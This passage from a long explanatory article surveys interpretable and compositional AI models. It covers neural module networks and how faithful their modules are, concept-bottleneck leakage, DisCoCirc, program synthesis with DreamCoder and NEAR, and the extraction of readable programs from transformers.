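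Types play a modest role in Symbolica's agent. The workspace enforces them, and Symbolica says this keeps errors from compounding over long stretches of reasoning. The agent must return a `FinalSolution` with two fields, `transform_code` and `explanation`. Both have the type `str`, which allows any text, so the type check cannot catch a false explanation. The code is more informative because a person can read it and run it on the examples, but that is true of any agent that answers with a program. Symbolica did not test the agent without types, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them rather than from the workspace, the delegation or the extra spending.

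Later evidence suggests that a persistent workspace can matter a great deal. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (March 25, 2026) reported a score of 36.08% on the public games of a harder, interactive benchmark, where Opus 4.6 alone had scored 0.25%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests.

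Other systems have since beaten Symbolica's scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three agents that scored between 99% and 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 the same month, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. ARC Prize tested Opus 5, and apparently GPT-6.2, on a semi-private set of puzzles, so these ARC-AGI-2 scores are not directly comparable with Symbolica's 85.28%.

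Symbolica does not appear to have published a model built on the 2024 plan. On April 1, 2026, its blog listed five posts, the oldest from December 2025, all about Agentica. The company may have unpublished work, but until it releases such a model, outsiders cannot test whether an architecture derived from category theory is easier to interpret after training.

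## Do typed modules do what their labels say after training?

Neural module networks offer a direct test, because their parts have names as well as types. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced them in *Neural Module Networks* (2015) to answer questions about images. A parser turns each question into a small program, and the system assembles a network for that question from reusable modules with these types:

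```
attend    : Image -> Attention
re-attend : Attention -> Attention
combine   : Attention × Attention -> Attention
classify  : Image × Attention -> Label
measure   : Attention -> Label
```

An attention is a map of the image with high numbers at the places a module selects. The question "What color is the truck?" becomes `classify[color](attend[truck])`, and "Where is the truck?" reuses `attend[truck]` with a different classifier. The follow-up paper *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) describes such systems under the heading "Deep networks as functional programs".

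The training data consist of questions, images and answers, with no labels showing where objects are in the images. Andreas and colleagues expected the modules to specialize as a by-product of learning to answer. Types can't enforce this specialization, since `attend[truck]` and `attend[dog]` have the same type. The system also mixed in the predictions of a recurrent network that read only the question, so it could answer "brown" to a question about a bear's colour regardless of the modules' output.

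*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced the parser with a network that learns to write the programs. This nearly halved the error rate on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn scenes, compared with the best attention-based systems. Hu and colleagues named modules such as `find`, `relocate`, `filter` and `count` based on their types and "potential functionality", but they state that training does not restrict what a module does.

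### A right answer from a wrong trace

Take the question "how many dogs are left of the cat?" and a picture that shows, from left to right, a dog, a ball, a dog, a cat and a dog. The program is

```
count(filter[dog](relocate[left of](find[cat])))
```

The table gives the intended output of each module, with one number per object, next to the outputs of a network in which `find` selects the ball instead of the cat:

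| Module | Intended output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| `find[cat]` | [0, 0, 0, 1, 0] | [0, 1, 0, 0, 0] |
| `relocate[left of]` | [1, 1, 1, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
| `filter[dog]` | [1, 0, 1, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
| `count` | 2 | 2 |

If `count` only added up the numbers it received, the faulty network would output 1, and training would correct `find`. But some versions of `count` also receive descriptions of the selected objects. When a large pretrained network computes these descriptions, each one can contain information about the question and the rest of the picture, so the description of a single dog may be enough for `count` to output 2. Because that answer is right, the loss is low and training leaves `find` as it is.

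A `count` module with learned weights can also hide an error in `find`, even if it receives only the map. Suppose every picture has five objects, and for the question "how many dogs are there?" `find` selects everything except the dogs. `count` can learn to subtract the number of selected objects from five, so the network answers correctly on every such picture even though `find` selects the wrong objects. In the picture above, `find` selects two objects and the network correctly answers 3.

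### Comparing the trace with the labels

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens. In their image task, NLVR2, a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around what each module should select. The researchers also supplied the correct programs so that parsing mistakes would not count against the modules.

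Their faithfulness score, F1, combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that are selected. A perfect score is 1, but the modules could reach at most 0.89 because they had to choose from boxes proposed by a separate object detector.

| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, a pretrained network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| `count` sees image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
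| `count` only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` discounts overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| the same, with words taken out of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| the same, with `find` and `filter` pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| the same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Of the modular networks, the one with the most flexible `count` module was the most accurate, but its intermediate outputs corresponded poorly to their labels. Making `count` less flexible more than doubled the score for how well the outputs matched their labels.

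Context also let one module perform another's function. In the phrase "red car", the pretrained network's representation of "car" may include the redness, so `find[car]` can return only the red cars, and `filter[red]` then removes nothing. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Subramanian and colleagues therefore blanked out the other words before computing the representation.

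Together the changes lowered the accuracy of the best modular network by 2.5 percentage points and raised average faithfulness to a little over half of the maximum possible. Individual scores varied widely. `find` scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, and 0.05 for safety pins.

On text, additional supervision made modules more faithful without lowering the answer score. Subramanian and colleagues used DROP, a set of questions about passages, which require steps such as counting or comparing. They annotated 215 questions and penalized each module by the negative logarithm of the attention it placed on the right words. A module that puts half its attention there gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that puts 1% there gets 4.6. Training with answers and some example programs gave an overall penalty of 11.2. Adding supervision from a heuristic that picks out relevant numbers and dates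 reduced it to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without supervision of their own also improved. The penalty for `find`, for example, fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

The choice of modules also mattered. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing raised the penalty from 6.5 to 8.4. Without a module that picks the largest number, a question about the longest touchdown reduces to `find[touchdown]`, which must find the longest one by itself. Another module, `extract-answer`, reads the answer straight from the passage. In networks trained without example programs, removing it improved the penalty from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

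Good performance on new questions is not a reliable sign that the modules' labels are right. On images, faithful modules did not cope better with new programs, and the least faithful network tended to generalize best. On text, by contrast, supervising the modules helped. Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions about maxima and "greater than", then tested it on minima and "less than". Supervision raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

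### Do modules divide the work by themselves?

In those networks, a program determined when each module ran. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied networks that have to work out a division of labour during training. They generated artificial data from known rules, such as

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where c says which rule applies and each rule has its own α and β. A network had as many modules as there were rules, and its output was a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, with weights that it also learned. Ideally, each module would take over one rule.

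Training about 20,000 models on 2 to 32 rules showed that this seldom happens. In one network with four rules, one module was never active and another handled two rules. Mittal and colleagues call this collapse, and one of their measures of it is

C = 1 − R · min p(m)

where R is the number of rules and p(m) is how often module m is active. Equal use gives 1 − 4 · ¼ = 0, and a module that is never used gives 1. Collapse and poor specialization both grew worse as the number of rules increased. Letting only c determine the weights, so that the other inputs could not distract the network, helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

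Mittal and colleagues found that networks usually performed best when the researchers assigned one module to each rule. Networks that had to learn the assignment only slightly outperformed a single undivided network. The rules were very simple and the researchers did not tune each model's settings, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Still, if training misses a one-to-one assignment when the data have exactly that structure, there is little reason to expect it to find one in messier data.

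### The wiring can prevent shortcuts

A designer can make some unwanted solutions impossible by limiting what each module receives. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Systematic Generalization* with questions such as "is there an A left of a B?" about small images of letters and digits. The 36 characters and four relations allow 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each left-hand character with only one other character, so the networks trained on 144 questions and had to answer the other 4,896.

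The researchers connected three modules in two ways. In the tree layout, two modules each receive the image and one of the characters, and the last module combines their outputs using the relation. In the chain, the second module receives the output of the first. The tree answered almost all the new questions correctly, while the chain did barely better than guessing.

This may be because the chain's second module can learn pairs. If A always appears with B in training, the module can respond to "A, then B" without learning to find B. In the tree, the module for finding B has no information about the other character. The chain learned the task with little difficulty when the training set included all 5,040 questions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

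Networks learned the layout successfully only from a good starting point. Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks to choose between the tree and the chain on the hardest version of the task. With one kind of module, networks made errors on 0.16% of the test questions when their initial probability of using the tree was 90%, and on 31.89% when it was 10%. When the layout was fixed as a tree but the network had to learn which word each module should use, the error rate was 27.19%. That rate fell to 2.82% with two partners per character and to 0.16% with eighteen, so more varied data can partly replace restrictions on the design.

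Separate modules can also help when the training data are biased. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) compared two designs on the same kind of question, one with a single shared module for the middle stage of processing and one with separate modules there for different sub-tasks. Both were almost perfect on new questions when each image contained five characters. When images contained only two, so that fewer characters appeared together and the training data were more biased, the design with separate modules did significantly better.

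### Reusing a module in another program

Programmers often discover what a function does when they call it from somewhere new. HOUDINI, which searches for typed programs over small neural networks, routinely reuses networks in this way. After each task, it freezes the networks it has trained and adds them to a library that later programs can call. Types keep the search manageable, but they record only such things as the shapes of arrays and whether a number is limited to the range from 0 to 1, so they don't show what a reused network does.

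Valkov and colleagues found that a network trained to count handwritten digits could also count toys in photographs, once a new network had learned to process the photographs. The new network was trained only on the total number of toys in each list of photographs, but their system, HOUDINI, could then reuse it to recognize individual toys. This intermediate step had therefore learned roughly its intended job without direct supervision. The program's `map` probably helped, because it applied the network to each image separately.

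In another experiment, HOUDINI learned to find the routes with the lowest total through a grid of digit images, where each digit was the value of its square. The program it found applies one learned step ten times, much like the Bellman-Ford algorithm. Its error on the digits was 1.50, compared with 1.76 for a baseline that carried over the early layers of the previous network. When HOUDINI reused the frozen step on a grid of speed-limit signs, its error was 3.31, compared with 2.08 for the baseline.

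Such transfer is weaker evidence about a label than it looks, because the network that reads the speed limits learns while connected to the frozen step and can adapt to whatever encoding that step requires. To show that the step takes a minimum, someone would have to give it known costs and check the output.

### Networks wired by grammar

Neural module networks get their program from a question, while the DisCoCat (distributional compositional categorical) framework gets it from grammar. A noun has type n, and a transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, meaning it needs a noun on each side and produces a sentence, s. The string diagram for "Alice loves Bob" has a box for each word, with the verb's two noun wires joined to Alice and Bob and only the sentence wire left free.

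A functor then replaces the boxes with arrays of numbers. Let Alice be [1, 0], Bob be [0, 1] and "loves" be the table V = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. The value of the sentence is

Σ aᵢ Vᵢⱼ bⱼ

where a is the subject and b is the object. "Alice loves Bob" gives 1 and "Bob loves Alice" gives 0, although both contain the same words. In a trained model, the grammar fixes the sum and training supplies the numbers.

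DisCoCat handles one sentence at a time. Its successor, DisCoCirc, gives each person or thing in a text a wire that runs from beginning to end. Each verb is a box that changes the wires of the people or things it involves, and later sentences attach to the ends of earlier ones. To answer a yes-or-no question, the model compares the story with the corresponding statement and with its negation, and chooses whichever overlaps more with the story.

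In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) trained a DisCoCirc model to tell whether two people in a story were going the same way. In the stories, people walk north or south, turn around and follow one another. The model's boxes were small quantum circuits. After training on stories with up to eight people, the model showed no significant loss of accuracy on stories with up to thirty. A transformer, an older kind of recurrent network and GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the longer stories, but Duneau and colleagues warn that the comparison was not direct, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The researchers also gave the DisCoCirc model an advantage by building in that "goes in the opposite direction of" means following someone and then turning around.

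The labels in this model are easy to check, because each word has its own box and some words obey known laws. For example, turning around twice should change nothing. The learned box for "turns around" rotates a quantum state by about half a turn, so applying it twice changes almost nothing. Applying it thirty times should also change nothing, but it has the same effect as applying it once, which implies an error of about six degrees per application.

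A later comparison found a more serious mismatch. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, trained quantum and ordinary neural versions of DisCoCirc on stories in which people move between rooms and handle objects. The questions had the form "Is Andrew in the park?" The comparison uses a score that penalizes any drop from training accuracy a to test accuracy b:

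(1 − 2(a − b)) · a

For example, accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75 give 0.57. Both versions scored about 0.52 on longer stories and 0.65 on stories with synonyms. On new combinations of familiar words, the quantum models scored above 0.6 and the neural models scored at most 0.5. So wiring a network by grammar did not by itself make it generalize well.

Duneau investigated why one of the quantum models performed poorly on longer stories by running fragments of the diagrams separately, such as Andrew moving to the park, and comparing the results. The model was poor at distinguishing who had entered a room, and when. It had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" This often gives the right answer in a short story, but in a longer one someone else is more likely to have been there. The grammar had correctly connected the question to Andrew's wire, but the trained boxes made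 too little use of that connection. Still, the separate boxes made the fault easier to locate than it would be in an undivided network.

*Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) applies DisCoCat to Arabic, where words themselves are composed of roots and patterns. A model that has learned the root k-t-b and the right verb pattern should be able to compute the meaning of *yaktubu*, "he writes", without having seen the word in training.

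### When a label carries extra information

Concept bottleneck models supervise every intermediate output. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes them as the composition of two functions: an encoder that predicts named concepts from the input, and a classifier that predicts the label from those concepts. People annotate the concepts in the training data, so each one has a correct answer.

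A concept can be accurate and still carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), the concept "young" comes to encode the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify a person as male.

For example, suppose a model has to predict people's sex, half of them are male, and age is unrelated to sex. The encoder gives "young" the value 0.9 for young men, 0.8 for young women, 0.2 for older men and 0.1 for older women. Rounded to yes or no, every value is correct. But the classifier receives the exact number, which reveals the person's sex.

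*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures this with a score for each concept:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value, and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. In the example, we can infer sex with certainty from the predicted value but learn nothing about it from the true value, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1 even though the predicted concept is 100% accurate.

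*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared the leakage of four designs, each trained once. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.0523. Concept embedding models, which replace each number with a list of numbers, scored 0.0982, and a probabilistic version scored 0.1084. An energy-based design scored only 0.0017, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, and a low score is a good sign only if the label depends on the concepts.

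The leakage measures are still new. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) validates its measure mainly on synthetic data with controlled leakage. It reports that the number of features and concepts strongly affects leakage, and that the stability of the measurement depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on information. In the example, rounding would remove the leak completely, but it can also remove information that the task needs. Some models add a bypass that carries other features of the input around the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that closing it can substantially reduce accuracy. If the named concepts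 are not sufficient for the task, the model must get the missing information some other way or it will get some answers wrong.

### What makes a label hold

Supervising intermediate outputs has worked best. It nearly halved the penalty on text without making the answers less accurate. But it constrains only what someone has annotated. In a concept model, for example, the label records whether a person is young, but not whether the module should output 0.8 or 0.9. Supervised modules therefore also need narrow interfaces that pass on little besides the labelled result. Their inputs need to be restricted too, as the tree layout and the out-of-context words show.

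Limiting modules so that they can't do one another's work also helps. A `count` module that can only add has to rely on `find`, but one that has access to the image can bypass it. This approach requires a module for every step of the task. Otherwise, other modules take over the missing step, as `find` did when there were no sorting modules.

None of these measures is sufficient alone, and even the best combination on photographs scored only 0.47 out of a possible 0.89. A module's name is a hypothesis about what it learned until someone compares its outputs with its intended job on a sample of real inputs.

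## Can the learned model itself be a readable program?

If training produced source code instead of unexplained weights, a reader could check each module's name against its definition. HOUDINI achieved this only partly, because the parts of its programs were still neural networks. Other systems learn the whole program or convert a trained network into one.

### Searching for a program

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that fits given examples. Suppose the examples are [3, 1, 2] ↦ 3 and [5, 8] ↦ 8. The search can work from the outside in, starting with a hole of type `Int`. Only functions that return a number can fill it, so the search never tries `reverse` there. If it tries `head`, which returns the first item of a list, the next hole has type `[Int]`. Now `reverse` and `sort` fit, but `length` doesn't. The search can reach programs such as `head (reverse (sort xs))`.

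Many programs fit the same examples, so the search also needs a preference among them. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, score a program ρ for a task x by

P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L)

The first factor measures fit. For exact examples, it is 1 if the program reproduces them all and 0 otherwise. The second factor depends on the library L of available functions and shrinks with every function the program uses. If each call is chosen from ten equally likely functions, the second factor is 1/1,000 for a program with three calls and 1/100,000 for one with five. A program that lists the training inputs and their answers also fits, but it gets longer with every example, so it soon scores badly.

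The same arithmetic makes long programs hard to find, so DreamCoder extends its library as it goes. For example, after solving "double every item" and "subtract one from every item" with little more than recursion, it rewrites both solutions in equivalent forms until they share a fragment, in this case `map`. There are about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings in this example, but a compact data structure lets the system search them in minutes. It adds a fragment to the library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Then it trains a neural network to predict which library functions suit a new task, and goes back to searching for programs.

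From 109 training tasks on lists, DreamCoder built a library of about 20 functions. It first found `filter`, used that to take the maximum of a list, used the maximum to find the nth largest item, and used that to sort. The sorting program takes five calls with the library and 32 without it. There are 10³² possible sequences of 32 calls with ten functions to choose from, but only about 24 million sequences of five calls with thirty functions.

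DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data, after first building vector operations from `map`, `fold` and arithmetic. In another run, it started from a few operations of the 1959 language Lisp, rediscovered fold and unfold, and then used them to define its other list functions. That run took about five days on 64 processors.

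### Programs with learned constants

Few rules for recognizing animal behaviour are exact, so a program for this needs adjustable numbers. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, present a system called NEAR. Its typed language has `map`, `fold`, `if` and weighted sums of measurements. NEAR looks for the architecture α and constants θ that minimize

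s(α) + ζ(α, θ)

where s is a cost for the program's structure and ζ is its error.

NEAR also works from the outside in, but it temporarily fills each remaining hole with a neural network of the right type and trains the result. The finished program contains no networks. A flexible network can do roughly anything a program in the same place could, so the error with networks in the holes is an optimistic estimate of the error after real code replaces them. Say the best finished program so far has a total cost of 0.30, and a half-built one has a structural cost of 0.12 and an error of 0.22 with networks in its holes. The half-built program's total cost is already 0.34, so the search can drop it and every program that would complete it.

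Shah and colleagues compared two versions of the search with a recurrent network on tracking data. The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

| Task | NEAR, best-first | NEAR, depth-first | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice: sniffing | 82.1% | 82.9% | 88.9% |
| Mice: nothing of interest | 70.6% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| Flies: seven actions | 87.2% | 87.6% | 96.3% |
| Basketball: who has the ball | 90.6% | 88.9% | 94.5% |

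One sniffing program did better than these averages, with 87% against 89% for the recurrent network. With its library functions written out, it scores each video frame like this, and a higher score means sniffing:

```
if 0.0217 * distance - 0.2785 > 0
then 3.7426 + (weighted sum of 4 accelerations)
else 1.822 - 0.2143 * distance
```

The program uses the mice's accelerations if they are far apart and the distance between them if they are close, with a shorter distance favoring sniffing. Shah and colleagues interpret this to mean that mice close together are sniffing, and that mice farther apart are sniffing if their accelerations are similar.

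The constants cast some doubt on this reading. The first branch applies at distances above 0.2785/0.0217, or about 12.8. The score is 1.82 at distance 0 and −0.32 at distance 10. At distance 20, with no acceleration, it is 3.74, so mice that are far apart and not accelerating get the highest score of the three. NEAR also blends the two branches of the `if` to keep the program trainable, giving the first a weight of σ(βc), where c is the value tested and β sets how sharply the weight shifts between branches. With β = 1, the branch for distant mice has a weight of 43% even at distance 0, so a reader who assumes an ordinary `if` would predict the wrong score.

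### Programs for what transformers compute

RASP, a small language published in 2021, describes the computations of a transformer in functional terms. Its `select` operation takes a list of keys, a list of queries and a yes-or-no test, and returns a table of which queries match which keys. This corresponds to attention. `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions, and functions applied to each position separately stand for the small networks between attention steps. To count how often each letter occurs in "abbc", a RASP program selects equal letters:

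| | a | b | b | c | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because the resulting network comes from a known program, researchers know what it computes and can use it to test interpretability methods. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 121 RASP programs for this purpose, all written by GPT-4. Compiled transformers are unusual, though, because their attention is all-or-nothing and they often have more layers than they need.

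In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that can be converted into Python. They restricted the architecture so that it keeps intermediate results as separate named variables. Each attention head reads one variable as its key, one as its query and one as its value, and learns a table that matches each possible value of the query variable to one value of the key variable. During training, each of these choices is a weighted mix of the options, and the weight gradually concentrates on one.

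On seven small tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 symbols, five of the programs were more than 99% accurate. The weakest, which ranks symbols by frequency, reached 75.69%. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, with longer inputs and more symbols. On recognizing names in news articles, however, a program had an F1 score of 76.1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer.

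These accuracies count each output symbol separately. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, also counted how often the whole output was right:

| Task | Symbols right | Whole outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each symbol | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
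| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even the counting program, which had a perfect score, made a mistake. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, it answered six. The cause is visible in the code. The program counts to seven correctly but then picks its answer from a list of labels that ends at six, because no training example had required a seven. This finding led Lee and colleagues to add examples with larger counts and retrain five models. All five were then correct on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

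Converting a network into code can also reduce its accuracy. At one point in training, an addition model that still blended its options rather than selecting one got 90.50% of outputs entirely right, while the Python program extracted from it at that point got 14.16%.

### Recovering a program from a trained transformer

It would be more useful to extract programs from unrestricted transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do this for small GPT-2-style models in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first rewrite the network as an equivalent program in a dialect of RASP, which requires replacing its normalization steps with linear ones. Then they remove as much of the program as they can without changing its answers much.

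For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a text, the first version of the program had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced it to three. The shortened program averages the characters with equal weight, which for "abbcb" gives 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, and outputs the character with the highest share.

The method's success depends on what the network learned. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, some models performed well on the longer inputs, and the method recovered programs from them. It also succeeded for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which models performed well. It failed for every task and language on which they did not, though all the models were of similar size. A recovered program counted as a success if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs,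 so it can still differ from the model on up to 10% of them.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, return to a restricted architecture but recover formulas instead of tables. Their extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, against 21 for an earlier method that used recurrent networks. One task was parity, which asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With x as the current bit and y as the previous one, the extracted code computes

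v = 3.57(y − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

Few readers would recognize this. Multiplying it out gives roughly 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01, and rounding the constants gives x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. Algebra software was able to simplify the expression because the learned constants happened to be close to those of a known formula, as they were in Le's model of the sine wave.

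### Writing only part of the network

A programmer who knows part of the solution can write that part and leave the rest to training. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) presents Cajal, a typed functional language for this. Its types require a program to use each variable exactly once, with some exceptions. This keeps programs linear. For example, it rules out a function that multiplies x by itself, which would use x twice and is not linear because doubling x quadruples the output.

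Cajal compiles "true" to [1, 0] and "false" to [0, 1], and a function to a table of weights. Negation becomes

[[0, 1], [1, 0]]

which swaps the two numbers. An uncertain [0.8, 0.2] becomes [0.2, 0.8]. In the same way, `if c then a else b` compiles to c₁a + c₂b, so a condition of [0.8, 0.2] gives 80% of a and 20% of b. If the compiled program jumped to one branch instead, the slope for the condition would be zero almost everywhere and training could not improve it. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved that compiled true-or-false programs give the same results as the originals.

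Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The network had to return a 1 unchanged and turn any other digit into a 1:

```
f image = if isOne image then image else toOne image
```

The conditional came from Cajal, and `isOne` and `toOne` were learned in training. An ordinary network with 627,200 weights learned to draw the same 1 for every input. The Cajal network, with no more weights to learn than the ordinary one, returned near-identical copies of most 1s.

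The program failed on a 1 that looked like a 2. The researchers found that the output of `isOne` was wrong and corrected it by hand, and the program then produced the right image. They then added a training penalty for mistakes by `isOne`, which fixed the error on that image. The correctness proof does not rule out this fault, because it covers the conditional but not what the two networks learn.

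A second experiment separated the effect of the program's types from the effect of its behaviour. The task was to tell whether two digits were both even or both odd. Networks containing the correctly compiled program learned fastest. A version that kept the types but replaced the compiled logic with random, trainable weights did slightly worse, and an ordinary network did worst. Cajal handles only true-or-false data and functions on that data, but *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) adds natural numbers and loops.

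### Symbolic search and simple functions

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a 2026 system built to solve the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles without neural networks. It evolves programs that compress the examples. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time on each puzzle. ARC Prize lists scores of 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% for the top three entries in its 2025 contest, which used a private set.

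Every step of AlexNot's reasoning can be inspected, and running it costs $0.000035 per puzzle. Symbolica's agent, which has a language model write the programs, scored 85.28% on the same public set at about 200,000 times the price. For now, systems without neural networks fail to solve most of these puzzles. Combining the two kinds of system may work better than using either alone. AlexNot and the neural winner of the 2025 contest together scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

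*Compositional Function Networks* (Li, 2026) keeps training by gradient descent but replaces neurons with familiar functions, such as sine waves, bell curves and polynomials, which the designer combines in sequence, in parallel or by conditions. Trained on noisy data from 2 sin(1.5t + 0.7854), a single sine unit learned an amplitude of 1.9988, a frequency of 1.4999 and a phase of 0.7864. Choosing a sine function fixed the meaning of each number before training. On a breast-cancer dataset, a larger network of this kind was 98.7% accurate, compared with 95.6% for XGBoost, a widely used method. That is a difference of three or four patients in about 114 test cases.

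On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Li reports 93.79% accuracy, and 96.24% after adding parts from conventional networks. But the set of permitted functions had grown to include convolutions with learned filters, which have a clear mathematical definition but share that property with every layer of an ordinary image classifier. Li concedes that the most accurate version gives up some direct interpretability, and leaves measuring how much to future work.

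### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write such programs directly. Suppose a shop charges €5, €7 and €9 to deliver parcels of 1, 2 and 3 kg, and asks a model for a function that fits. It might return either of these:

```
charge kg = 3 + 2 * kg

charge kg = if kg == 1 then 5 else if kg == 2 then 7 else 9
```

Both pass the three examples. A reader can see that the second will charge €9 for a 50 kg parcel, but would find the same fault in a neural network only by testing it with a heavy parcel.

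The model that wrote the code remains opaque. Nobody can tell by inspecting it why it chose one version over another, and a comment it adds to the code may be false. This matters little for a short program, because the code alone determines what the program does. DreamCoder relies on the same separation between model and program. A neural network suggests which programs to try, but the system accepts only those that fit the examples.

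The separation breaks down if the program calls a language model while it runs. A line such as `if ask_model "Is this customer angry?"` is easy to read, but its behaviour depends on billions of weights. Long programs also weaken the separation, because reviewers have to trust the author for any code they can't follow.

### How far readers get

The cat network can be written as one line of code with 25,153 constants, so writing a model as code isn't enough to make it transparent.

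Lee and colleagues provide a demanding test of reading, because they tried to explain programs of more than 2,000 lines that rank symbols by frequency. Given [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the right output is [4, 3, 1], but one program returned [4, 4, 1]. They traced the second place and found a step that correctly counts four 4s. The program then multiplies this count by learned weights and adds the results to the scores of the candidate answers:

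| | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the program would have scored 3 above 4. The trace fully explains this error. But the program has 96 learned components, and later steps can also use a count, so Lee and colleagues could not recover the overall ranking method. A program trained on more data, with more ties, returned [4, 1, 1] for the same input, again because a correct count shifted the scores toward the wrong output.

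Shorter programs can be just as disjointed. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines. One of its attention heads looks for a 1 when filling the first two places and for a 4 when filling the next four. If it finds the digit, the program becomes somewhat more likely to put it in that place. This rule is easy to state, but it is only one of many partial rules that the program combines. The researchers suggest understanding such programs as collections of readable features instead of as single algorithms.

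NEAR can produce shorter but less accurate programs by giving more weight to structural cost. One very short program for sniffing uses only the mice's positions, and Shah and colleagues could summarize it in a sentence: the intruder is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. The program is simple enough for a reader to see that this is a poor definition of sniffing. Its F1 score was 0.22, compared with 0.48 for a recurrent network. A deeper program reached 0.46, but Shah and colleagues found it harder to interpret.

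A library shortens programs without this loss of accuracy, but the reader then has to learn the library. DreamCoder's five-call sorting program is clear to anyone who knows that one of its functions returns the nth largest item. That function is built from earlier ones, four layers deep. The system added them because they saved space, which doesn't guarantee that they match ideas people already have, although in this case they did. Ellis and colleagues also recognized polygons, circles and spirals among the functions it had learned for drawing. In all these cases, the readers were the researchers who had trained the programs and knew what each one was supposed to do.

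## How does category theory define an interpretation of a model?

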